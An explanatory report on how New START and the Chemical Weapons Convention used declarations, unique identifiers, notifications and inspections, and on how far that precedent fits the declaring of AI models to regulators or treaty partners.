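# Unique identifiers and data exchanges in arms control as a precedent for declaring AI models

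## What is a declaration in arms control, and what would one be for an AI model?

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal statement of what it holds or does. A state might declare how many missiles it has and at which bases, or which of its factories make a chemical that could also be used as a weapon. The other parties to the agreement, or an international body acting for them, may then compare the declaration with what is actually there.

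New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, entered into force in 2011 and capped the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Each side gave every missile and heavy bomber under the treaty its own number and kept the other side's records of them up to date. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two arsenals without legally binding limits for the first time in decades (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026), and nothing has replaced it. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced no arms-control commitments when they met in Shenzhen that November (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, has been in force since 1997. Its members declare any chemical weapons they have once, and their relevant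 chemical industry every year.

Some researchers want to apply this method to artificial intelligence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, starts from the worry that even if states could agree on rules for AI, they might be unable to check that others followed them. One answer is a model declaration, a statement to a regulator or treaty partner that a given AI model exists, with agreed facts about it. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on how declarations helped to catch violations in arms control, and on how closely a model resembles a missile.

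### How states check a declaration

The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written in 2011 when New START was new, defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement.

The parties first make a full declaration, called a baseline, and record later changes against it. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, inspectors visited the sites soon after the first exchange of data and compared the data with what they found. A baseline can reveal sensitive information. *Innovating Verification*, a set of studies from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, includes a report on baseline declarations of warheads and nuclear materials, which is partly about how to check them without exposing such information.

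A baseline soon goes out of date as weapons move, for example when a missile leaves for repair or a new one arrives from the factory. A notification is a message that reports one such change. Suppose the baseline lists 50 missiles at a base, and notifications then report that two have left and one has arrived. The other side now expects 49. If its inspectors count 50, they have found either a clerical mistake or a violation, and can ask their hosts to explain the extra missile.

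From time to time the parties also give each other an updated copy of the whole declaration, which is called a data exchange. The exchange adds information only when its figures differ from those the other side has worked out from the notifications. A difference means that somebody has missed a notification or sent a false one. Data exchanges also stop small errors from piling up for years.

All of this information comes from the state it describes, so two kinds of monitoring are used to check it. On-site inspections are visits by the other party or an international body to compare a declaration with what is there. National technical means are satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to monitor another state. The Congressional Research Service lists photoreconnaissance satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance, and reports that the United States and Russia collected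 most of their verification information through national technical means. Both countries would run these systems even without a treaty, whereas inspections require a treaty and cover only the places it opens to inspectors.

Satellites and on-site inspections make up for each other's weaknesses. Satellites can cover a whole country but show only the outside of things, while inspectors can read the number on an individual missile but only at sites on the agreed list. Negotiators can make satellite monitoring more effective by writing what the Congressional Research Service calls collateral constraints into the treaty. One such constraint bans activities that interfere with the other side's monitoring. Another requires all weapons under the treaty to be kept at specified facilities, so a photograph of a single missile parked in a forest is evidence of a violation, without anyone having to establish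 the national total first.

Analysts who compare sources still end up with ambiguous pictures, and whether a country has broken the agreement is ultimately a political decision. A government that concludes there was a violation can raise it with the other side, adjust its own forces or, in extreme cases, leave the treaty. The United States has therefore set a modest test, calling a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. A treaty can pass that test even if small or brief breaches go undetected.

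### Correct and complete

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a wholesaler that pays tax on its stock sends the tax office a list of 400 refrigerators in a warehouse, each with a serial number. An auditor picks thirty entries from the list and looks for those refrigerators in the warehouse. If one is a larger and more expensive machine than its entry describes, the list is incorrect. She then picks thirty refrigerators from the warehouse floor and looks up their serial numbers on the list. If one has no entry, the list is incomplete.

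However, both tests take place inside the building. If the wholesaler rents a second warehouse and has never mentioned it, she could count everything in the first one correctly and learn nothing about the second. To find it, she needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a rental contract or a remark from a delivery driver.

A declaration is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it should have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs, uses the same terms. Its training material links correctness to assurance that a state has not diverted the material it declared, and completeness to assurance that it has no undeclared material.

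The agency's history suggests that finding undeclared sites is harder than checking declared ones. Baker reports that its older inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. The agency now looks for secret sites using its own analysis and voluntary tips from national intelligence services, then investigates suspicious locations.

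Baker judges nuclear verification favourably overall. The strongest systems, including the strengthened IAEA rules and the INF Treaty and New START regimes, have no known major failure, and the states that hid facilities from the older system were found out or gave up before they had a weapon. This record is limited evidence, because it contains only a few known attempts at serious violation and would not include violations that nobody noticed.

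### What an AI model is

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the system performs well. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, and both are stored as files on a disk. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

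Training takes weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model's weights along the way. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. One training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, each a working model, although the early ones perform badly.

A file of model weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto chips. A running copy is one set of those weights, loaded and answering requests. A company with many customers runs many copies from the same file at once, and starts or stops them as demand changes over the day.

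Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually to make it better at some task or to change how it behaves. It needs far less computing than the original training and produces a new set of weights. The developer or anyone else who has the weights can do it.

The last term, the hash, is the closest to a serial number. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single digit in a file changes its hash. A company could therefore declare a checkpoint by its hash, and an inspector with access to the file could recompute the hash in minutes and compare. This check is more exact than any available to someone looking at a missile, but it only identifies the file. If an engineer rounds all the weights slightly to save memory, the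 hash changes completely, while the model answers almost exactly as it did before.

### Two differences between a missile and a model

A missile can be in only one place, so when it leaves a base, that base has one fewer. The sum with the 49 missiles relies on this. A model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy exactly. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, the 800 gigabytes in the example above reach another building in about eleven minutes, and the original stays where it was. A notification that a copy has been sent therefore does not reduce the count at the place it left. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that weights that have left a provider's control "cannot be recalled", and nobody can undo the transfer unless the recipient cooperates. The old American standard, detection in time to respond, is much harder to meet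 when the violation takes eleven minutes.

The other difference is the pace of change. A missile stays much the same for decades, so last year's description of it is still reasonably accurate. A model is often revised. Its developer may fine-tune it several times in the months after release, and if the weights are public, other people will produce variants that the developer never hears of. Anyone drafting a rule for model declarations has to decide which of these changes create a new item on the list and which are only maintenance, a question missile negotiators could largely avoid.

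Baker's optimism about AI treaties concerns rules on large-scale training, which inspectors would check through mechanisms built into specialised chips. Each chip is a single physical object that does not change much, so the nuclear comparison suits chips better than it suits the model files they produce.

### Does any agreement require model declarations today?

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force appears to require anyone to declare AI models to another state or an international body.

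Diplomats also use the word "declaration" for a joint statement of intentions, and two recent declarations on AI are of this kind rather than the arms-control kind. On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers among them committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The text sets up no list of models and no exchange of data between states, and neither the United States nor China signed it. A week later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the security of AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is Washington's current name for AI).

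The most formal candidate is the AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty has not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU.

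More ratifications would not turn the convention into a declaration regime. Article 24 requires each party to report periodically on the measures it has taken to apply the convention, and Article 25 has parties exchange "relevant and useful information" as appropriate, which lets them choose what to share. The convention does not cover national defence or, for the most part, research on systems not yet made available for use. A laboratory's newest and most capable model would normally be one of those systems.

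The United States and China have less in writing. Their September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted, although American officials had announced plans for a channel to report AI incidents. By mid-November that channel was not yet working, VOA reported. It would carry news of accidents, whereas notifications under New START reported routine changes in what each side held. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese and Western researchers are still asking what the two countries could verify. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues,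 2026) concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

The nearest thing to a binding model declaration is in European Union law. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes how the Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model who wants to operate in the single market to document the model's technical details for regulators. This duty covers 27 countries and carries heavy fines. But only companies have to report, and no government has to tell another anything about the models it holds.

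## How did New START keep track of individual missiles?

The United States and Russia signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Treaty text* (2010). It was to last ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the parties agreed on 3 February 2021 to extend it for five more.

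The detailed rules are in a Protocol and three annexes. The U.S. State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate in 2010 before its vote on the treaty, explains them most fully. It gives the American reading of the text, although it reports some of what the Russian negotiators said.

### What the treaty limited

Each country had seven years, until February 2018, to bring its forces under three limits:

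- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

The missiles were land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Heavy bombers are long-range aircraft equipped for nuclear weapons. A launcher holds and fires a missile, and may be an underground silo, a large truck or a tube in a submarine. A missile counted as deployed while it was in or on an operational launcher. When a crew removed the missile, even for maintenance, both became non-deployed.

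The presidents' first plan, in 2009, limited only deployed weapons and warheads. Negotiators later added the limit of 800 because a country with hundreds of empty silos could quickly fill them and "break out" of the treaty.

Warheads were harder to count. New START's predecessor, START I, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, even if a missile carried fewer. New START counted the warheads actually fitted to each deployed missile. Each deployed bomber, however, counted as one warhead. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have been zero, even though a bomber can carry several.

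New START's limits did not apply to missiles in storage, but the treaty still required each one to carry an identifying number and have an entry in the database. Either side could deploy a stored missile by loading it into an empty launcher, so each wanted to know how many the other had in storage and where they were.

### The number on each missile

New START defines a unique identifier, or UID, as a string of digits, or of letters and digits, that the owner applies to only one missile or bomber.

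Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each country applied the numbers "using its own technology" and decided how large to make them. The U.S. State Department explains that a procedure that works well for one country may be inefficient for the other. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. A country could not change a number once it had applied and reported it.

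The owner had to put the number on the missile's first stage, the section that fires first at launch. The number was often hidden there, because some missiles are kept in and fired from a closed tube called a launch canister, and American submarine missiles may sit in a loading tube. In these cases the owner repeated the number on the outside of the canister or container. Once the missile was in a launcher, the owner also put the number on the launcher or, for land-based missiles, near it. The number had to be large enough to read from the spot the hosts chose for inspectors.

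A UID was a serial number rather than a tamper-proof seal, which shows damage if somebody opens the thing it closes. Seals are most useful when the inspectors supply them, but the inspected country supplied the UIDs, and the annex does not require them to be hard to copy or remove. An inspector who read a number on a canister had to trust that the missile inside had the same one, as the inspected country claimed. The number was useful because it had to match a record that the inspecting country already held.

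START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 and which expired in December 2009, assigned unique identifiers to far fewer weapons than New START. Its rules, in the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, covered only ICBMs for mobile launchers. These missiles are the hardest to track by satellite because, unlike silos, their launchers can be driven into a forest. START I already gave each side five days to report a change in its forces, according to the U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol*, but the report had to include a unique identifier only if the change involved one of these mobile missiles.

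In some ways START I was stricter about the missiles it did number. When a new mobile missile left the factory, its owner had to report the numbers on its canister and first stage as a matched pair. Inspectors could then read the first-stage number if the missile was removed from its canister to be destroyed. START I also stationed permanent monitors at the gates of certain missile factories, and the host country had to tell them each new missile's number before it left.

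New START's preamble calls for verification that is simpler and cheaper than START I's. The treaty replaced START I's permanent monitors at the factory gate with a notice sent two days before a missile left. It also extended unique identifiers to every missile and heavy bomber, including missiles in silos and submarines.

### The database and its timetable

The numbers were part of a shared database. Each country supplied data on its own forces, covering how many weapons of each type it had at each base, storage site, repair shop and test range, and where those places were. It also supplied technical details, such as the length and diameter of each type of missile, and diagrams of the sites that inspectors could visit. Receiving the first set of data did not mean that a country agreed with it.

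The deadlines were as follows.

| Deadline | What was due |
|---|---|
| 45 days after signature (23 May 2010) | Diagrams of the sites open to inspection |
| 45 days after the treaty took effect (22 March 2011) | The first full database, accurate as of 5 February 2011 |
| 60 days after the treaty took effect (6 April 2011) | The right to begin inspections |
| 30 days after the end of each six-month period | A complete updated database |
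| Five days after an event | A notification of any change in the data, except on warheads |
| 48 hours before the event | A notification that a solid-fuelled missile would leave its factory |
| 30 days before work starts | A notification of intent to destroy a weapon or convert it to another use |
| 20 days into each calendar year | The numbers and types of weapons due for destruction or conversion that year |

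The six-month periods began on 1 March 2011, so the full updates described each country's forces at the end of every August and February.

The main gap in the five-day rule was that a country could add warheads to a missile or remove them without reporting it until the next full update. If it did so at the start of a six-month period, the other side might wait nearly seven months to see the change, which would then appear only in the totals. An inspection could shorten the wait, because the hosts had to tell the visiting team how many warheads were on each deployed missile at that base.

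Most messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that each government ran for the purpose. The *Annex on Notifications to the Protocol to the Treaty* contains a standard form for each kind of message. Every message had a code giving the sender, the year, a running number and the number of the form. A message marked RNC/SOA 14-0212/3 would be the 212th that the Russian centre sent in 2014, on Format 3, the form for changes in data. The running numbers also made it possible to spot missing messages, since an American official who received message 212 straight after message 210 would know that one was missing. If a message was unclear, the receiver could send a query on another standard form, and the sender had to answer it.

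### One missile from factory to test launch

Suppose that in June 2014 a Russian factory finishes a solid-fuelled ICBM of a type carried in a canister on a truck, and numbers it 5117. The missile and its number are invented, but the forms and deadlines in this example come from the treaty.

Russia sends the United States a Format 9 notification at least 48 hours before a missile leaves the factory. It lists the type of missile, how many are leaving, their UIDs, the factory's name and coordinates, and the date. The missile becomes subject to the treaty when it leaves. The notice gives the United States at least two days to point a satellite at the factory and check whether a missile of that type comes out. It cannot send inspectors, because the treaty does not open factories to inspection.

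A missile could spend no more than 30 days in transit between two declared sites. If number 5117 leaves the factory for a storage site on 3 June, it has to arrive by 3 July. If it arrives that day, Russia has until 8 July to report the arrival on Format 3, which gives the missile's type, its UID, the location, the date, the change in the number of missiles at the site and the new total, in this case 12 instead of 11.

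If American inspectors choose this site, their hosts give them a written count of the missiles there and a diagram showing where they are. The inspectors can read the UID on each of the 12 canisters, and should find number 5117 and no number that the database lists at another site. They can measure the missiles in their canisters to check that they are the declared type. They can confirm that canisters declared empty are empty, and look inside buildings and vehicles large enough to hide a missile.

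When the missile moves to an ICBM base, Russia must send another Format 3 notification. Once a crew there loads it onto a truck launcher, Russia has five days to report that number 5117 has changed from non-deployed to deployed. The base's count of deployed missiles rises from 26 to 27. The missile now counts towards the limit of 700 and its warheads count towards the limit of 1,550, although Format 3 has no space for the number of warheads.

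The truck may then drive into the countryside. The treaty did not restrict where deployed mobile launchers went, because both countries believed that missiles were stabilising if they were hard to find and so likely to survive a first strike. The database still lists number 5117 at its home base.

Inspectors who visit the base can read the UIDs of all the non-deployed missiles there, but of only one deployed missile, which they choose. They compare the number on its launcher or canister with the database and count the warheads. They check number 5117 on that visit only if they choose it over the other 26.

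Some years later the missile develops a fault and a crew takes it off its truck. Within five days, Russia reports that the missile and the launcher are both non-deployed. The count of deployed missiles falls by one and the missile's warheads leave the warhead total, but the empty launcher still counts towards the limit of 800. Russia has another 30 days to deliver the missile to a repair facility, then five to report that it has arrived. Inspectors can visit repair facilities and read the UID on every missile there, so they can check a claim that number 5117 is in the workshop.

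Suppose Russia then moves the repaired missile to a test range for a test launch, again reporting the change on Format 3. Before the launch it sends Format 15, which gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload will come down. Unlike Formats 3 and 9, Format 15 has no space for a UID, so the Americans learn that a missile of some kind will fly on a given day but not which one.

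The United States learns which missile was launched only afterwards. The launch leaves Russia with one missile fewer, which changes the data, so Russia must send another Format 3 within five days to remove number 5117 from the test range. American satellites and radars can confirm that something flew on that date. Inspectors at the range before the test could have read the UID if the missile was on a truck, but not if it was in a test silo, where the number is too hard to reach. No other missile may take the number after the launch. The empty canister might still show it, which is one reason the right to look inside canisters mattered.

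Russia could instead have destroyed the missile on the ground. It would then have had to send three messages, each with the UID. Format 21 was due 30 days before the work began, Format 22 within five days of the start and Format 23 within five days of the end. The destroyed missile would then have stayed available for inspection for 30 days. Twice a year, each country also had to let destroyed solid-fuelled missiles accumulate, about a quarter of the year's total each time, so that the other could see at least half of them in two visits.

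### Weapons that went abroad

The treaty barred both countries from giving strategic weapons to anyone else, except under arrangements that already existed. The only American arrangement was with the United Kingdom, whose submarines carry Trident II missiles that the United States supplies. When one of these missiles went to Britain or came back, the United States had to send a Format 7 notification giving the missile's type and UID and the date and place of the transfer. Otherwise, a missile sent to Britain would have disappeared from the American total with no launch or destruction to explain it.

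Russia's test range at Leninsk in Kazakhstan, which it leases and uses to launch ICBMs, was a special case. Russia had to report within five days when a missile went there or returned, again identifying it by UID. The missile stayed listed at the Russian site it had come from, because Leninsk was not a declared facility.

Bombers travel much more than missiles, so the database had two entries for each bomber, one for its permanent base and one for its current location. A B-52 from North Dakota on a long visit to Europe would still be listed as based in North Dakota. The country that owned a bomber had to report any visit longer than 24 hours, giving the aircraft's UID, and report again when the visit ended. For visits abroad, it had to name only a broad region, such as Northern Europe. Bombers counted towards the limits only at their home base, so none counted twice.

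### Ten inspections of one type and eight of the other

Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten, which the treaty calls Type One, were at bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and bombers, which held the deployed weapons. Inspectors there checked the numbers of deployed and non-deployed weapons, and counted the warheads on one missile or the nuclear weapons on up to three bombers. The other eight, called Type Two, were mainly at storage sites, repair shops, test ranges and other places with only non-deployed weapons. Type Two inspections also covered destroyed or converted weapons, and checked that the owner had not put former sites back into use.

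A country could visit no more than two bases twice in the same year under the Type One quota, and it could visit any one site at most twice a year under the Type Two quota. It could have only one inspection under way in the other country's territory at a time. Exhibitions, at which a country showed the other a new type of missile or the first example of a converted weapon, did not count toward the quotas.

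The timing of inspections gave the hosts little opportunity to hide anything. An inspecting country had to give at least 32 hours' notice of an inspection, but did not have to say where it would be. The team, of up to ten people from a list the hosts had already approved, landed at one of two agreed airports and had four hours to name the site. Once it did, the hosts had one hour to stop moving missiles, launchers and anything large enough to contain them out of the site, and 24 hours to get the team there.

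A base might be half empty for legitimate reasons, because its submarines were at sea or its missile trucks were on patrol. The hosts therefore had to tell inspectors at the airport how many deployed weapons were at the base. If fewer than half of an ICBM base's deployed missiles were there, the inspectors could choose another site or fly home without using up an inspection. The threshold was 30 per cent for submarine missiles and 70 per cent for bombers.

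Counting warheads was the most delicate part because neither side wanted to reveal what its warheads looked like. The hosts could cover each warhead, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five metres away. If the hosts said an object beside the warheads was a decoy or ballast, they had to satisfy the inspectors that it was not nuclear, and could use a neutron detector to do so.

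When inspectors found a discrepancy, they could ask for an explanation. If the explanation did not resolve it, the hosts had to photograph the object or building in question. If a silo declared empty turned out to contain a missile, the inspectors could count the warheads on that missile as well as on the one they had chosen. They recorded all this in a signed report, which had room for comments by both sides. The inspectors had no power to declare a violation, but either government could take an unresolved question to a joint body called the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

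These were spot checks. Ten Type One inspections a year could examine at most ten deployed missiles, out of forces of up to 700 missiles and bombers, so inspectors did not read the UIDs on most deployed missiles in any given year. They checked non-deployed missiles more thoroughly, because they could read nearly every UID at a site they visited. Some places were closed to inspectors, including shipyards, which both countries considered too sensitive. For this reason, and because both countries expected to track the submarines by satellite, the treaty listed a submarine in overhaul at its home base rather than at the shipyard.

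### How much the system was used

The totals usually quoted for the whole treaty are 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications for both countries combined. The inspections all took place between April 2011 and March 2020, when the two governments paused them because of the pandemic. The notification count runs to early 2023, around when Russia suspended its participation.

The two countries made about as many inspections as the treaty allowed, so both must have used nearly all of their quotas. Each could make 18 a year, for a combined 324 in the treaty's first nine years, and inspections stopped just after the tenth year began.

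The two rival governments sent each other an average of between five and six notifications a day for 12 years. This shows that they could report daily, in a fixed format, on forces whose exact state each would once have treated as secret. Some notifications were administrative, such as flight plans for the inspectors' aircraft, so the total is not a count of missile movements.

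## What must states declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

New START covered weapons owned by the two governments that signed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and most of what they declare each year belongs to private companies that make products such as ink, plastics and medicines. Governments must first collect the information from these companies.

Article III of the Convention requires a state to declare its chemical weapons once, when it joins. Article VI requires it to report every year on the parts of its chemical industry that could help to make such weapons. The Verification Annex contains the detailed rules for both. States send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which the Convention set up and which also sends out inspectors.

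Many poisons have ordinary uses, so the negotiators could not just ask states for a list of poisons. The Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that suits that purpose. A waterworks can legally keep a tank of chlorine, for example, but an artillery shell filled with it is a chemical weapon.

### The declaration on joining

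A state must submit its first declaration within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it. According to the OPCW's *Article III*, it must declare whether it has any chemical weapons and, if it does, give their "precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory".

A state must also declare any chemical weapons it has sent or received since 1 January 1946, and any plants it has had since then for making them, including closed ones. For each plant, it lists the chemicals made there, with dates and tonnages. Inspectors can compare these figures with the state's current stock. If a plant made 500 tonnes of nerve agent in the 1970s and the state declares 300 tonnes today, the state has to account for the other 200. The state must also declare laboratories and test ranges built mainly to develop chemical weapons, name the tear gases it keeps for riot control, and submit a plan for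 destroying its weapons.

Under the Verification Annex, states must submit a separate inventory of each storage site, with its coordinates and a diagram of the bunkers. An entry might list 4,000 artillery shells of 155 millimetres, each filled with three kilograms of the nerve agent sarin, 12 tonnes in total. It gives no serial numbers for the shells. Inspectors visit soon after the declaration arrives, to count the shells and confirm what is in them. They can seal the bunkers as they go, so that they would notice if somebody moved shells out of one they had already counted. They normally remove the seals when the inventory is complete.

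States were supposed to destroy all the chemical weapons they declared, whereas New START's database described forces that both countries meant to keep. The OPCW (2025) reported that eight states had declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, plus 417,833 unfilled munitions and related items, and that it had verified the destruction of all of them. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Fourteen states declared 97 production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to permitted uses. One of the eight states that declared weapons has asked the OPCW not to name it, so the report calls it "a State Party".

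These totals cover only what states declared. Syria hid part of its programme when it joined the convention, and inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared weapons there since its government fell in December 2024 (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026).

States may also have to add to an honest first declaration for decades, because old shells keep turning up. By the end of 2024, 19 states had declared 157,445 chemical weapons made before 1946, and had destroyed about 78 per cent of them. Japan left other chemical weapons in China during the Second World War, and both countries now declare them. China's figure was 153,677 items and Japan's was 153,665.

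### Three lists of chemicals

The Convention needed a more exact test for industry than an owner's purpose. Its Annex on Chemicals has three lists, called schedules. The UK government (2016) says they roughly reflect how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare.

Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have almost no other use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 contains other toxic chemicals and ingredients for weapons that industry uses in moderate amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in very large amounts, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

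A company has to report only if it handles more than a certain amount of a covered chemical in a year, and the OPCW may inspect it only if it handles more than a second, higher amount.

| Type of chemical | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount, except at laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with a star | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
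| Schedule 2, rest of part A | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Convention sets a lower level for declaring Schedule 2 plants than for inspecting them, so the OPCW has a record of many plants before they become large enough to inspect. At the end of 2024, members had declared 457 Schedule 2 sites, of which 229 were above the inspection level. The declaration levels are in the Verification Annex, in the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The inspection levels are in *Thresholds*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention.

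States must declare sites that produce, process or consume Schedule 2 chemicals above a threshold. The Convention defines production as forming a chemical through a reaction, processing as a physical step such as purifying it, and consumption as converting it into something else. The duty applies if a site passed the threshold in any of the previous three years, so stopping for a year does not end it. For Schedule 3 chemicals, states must declare only the sites that produce them. Most mixtures count only if they contain a high enough concentration of the chemical. A document from NACWC gives the minimum as one per cent for the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 and 30 per cent for the ingredients in part B.

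Most of the world's declared plants fall in the last row of the table. These "other chemical production facilities" make organic chemicals that are on none of the lists, but the same equipment could often make other chemicals. Their declarations contain little detail. A state gives each site's address, the approximate number of plants there and a rough range for their output, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. India declared 680 units of all kinds in 2023, up from 415 in 2007, and 602 of the 680 were in this class.

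### Reports on plans and reports on results

States declare planned activity at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites at least 60 days before the year begins, and actual activity within 90 days after it ends. The OPCW learns from the first declaration when a plant will be running, and can later compare it with the second. If a company adds an activity after the state has declared its plans, the state must declare the addition at least five days before it starts. Plans for Schedule 1 facilities are due earlier, 90 days before the year begins. For the "other" plants, states declare only past activity.

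Under these rules, states had to declare their 2026 plans involving Schedule 1 chemicals by 2 October 2025 and those involving Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals by 1 November 2025. Reports on what plants did in 2025 were due on 31 March 2026. By that day 72 states had sent theirs, including six that reported having nothing to declare, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For 2024, 76 states met the deadline, and 101 had reported by March 2026. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

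### One plant, from first report to inspection

In this hypothetical example, a British company decides in the summer of 2024 to make 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2025. Makers of ink and textile dyes use thiodiglycol, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas, so the Convention lists it in part B of Schedule 2. The deadlines in the example are the Convention's actual deadlines.

The company first tells the British national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW. Every member of the Convention must have one. British law requires companies to supply this information and let inspectors in, and the office collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

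Because 40 tonnes is above the one-tonne threshold, Britain has to include the site in the plans it sends to the OPCW by 1 November 2024. Britain gives the owner, the address, the plant's location within the site, and how much the company expects to make and when. When the company decides in May 2025 to make another Schedule 2 chemical in the same building, Britain has to tell the OPCW at least five days before that work begins.

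After the end of the year, the company reports that it actually made 46 tonnes of thiodiglycol and sold 38, including eight to Germany. Britain sends the site's figures to the OPCW by 31 March 2026. It also adds them to its national totals for thiodiglycol, which list exports by country. Germany should report the eight tonnes as an import from Britain.

The site is well above the ten-tonne inspection level, and the OPCW selects it for inspection that spring. The Verification Annex requires at least 48 hours' notice before the team arrives and limits the inspection to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Officials from the national authority accompany the inspectors. A guide for escorts from NACWC tells them to clear up any doubts and protect the company's confidential information.

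The inspectors have to confirm that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, that the declared quantities are right, and that nobody has diverted thiodiglycol to a weapons programme. They look at the raw material delivery areas, the outside of the reactors, the pipes, the storage tanks and the waste treatment, and they read production and sales records. Suppose these records show that the company had five tonnes in its tanks at the start of 2025. With 46 tonnes made and 38 sold that year, and none made or sold since, 13 tonnes should still be there. If the gauges show nine, the inspectors ask where the other four went. The company may have recorded a sale in the wrong month or lost some in a spill, and either should have left other records that the team can check.

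### Tonnes instead of serial numbers

Nothing in this example has a unique number like the UID on a missile. The Convention tracks sites, quantities and flows because one tonne of thiodiglycol is interchangeable with another. A number on a drum would identify only the drum, since the owner could pour the contents into another drum or mix two batches in a tank without breaking any rule, as long as the totals were still correct.

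Quantities of chemicals are harder to check than numbers of missiles. One extra missile is a clear discrepancy, but a plant that handles 46 tonnes of liquid always loses a little in pipes and filters, and its gauges are imperfect, so a shortfall of 50 kilograms may mean nothing. At a bigger plant, the same percentage error can conceal a larger missing amount. Thresholds are lower for the more dangerous chemicals because less than a tonne of them could do serious harm.

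Copies of an AI model are as interchangeable as batches of a chemical, but counting them by quantity would not help. The inspectors' calculation works only because the 38 tonnes the company sold are no longer in its tanks, whereas a company that sells a copy of a model can still keep the model.

### Why importers and exporters disagree

The OPCW can also compare trade declarations, because two governments should report the same shipment. Their reports often differ. Declarations for 2023 showed 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The two governments' figures did not match for 567 of those 807 (70 per cent), and these mismatches involved 89 countries.

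For years the convention's members had no common definition of "import" and "export". According to a World Trade Organization guide to export rules, they agreed in 2008 to define an import as the physical movement of a chemical into a member's territory from another state. The definition excludes goods that are only passing through. It applies only to declarations under the convention, so customs offices can keep counting in other ways. A declaration based on customs statistics may still list a shipment as going to the port where it changed ships instead of the country that received it.

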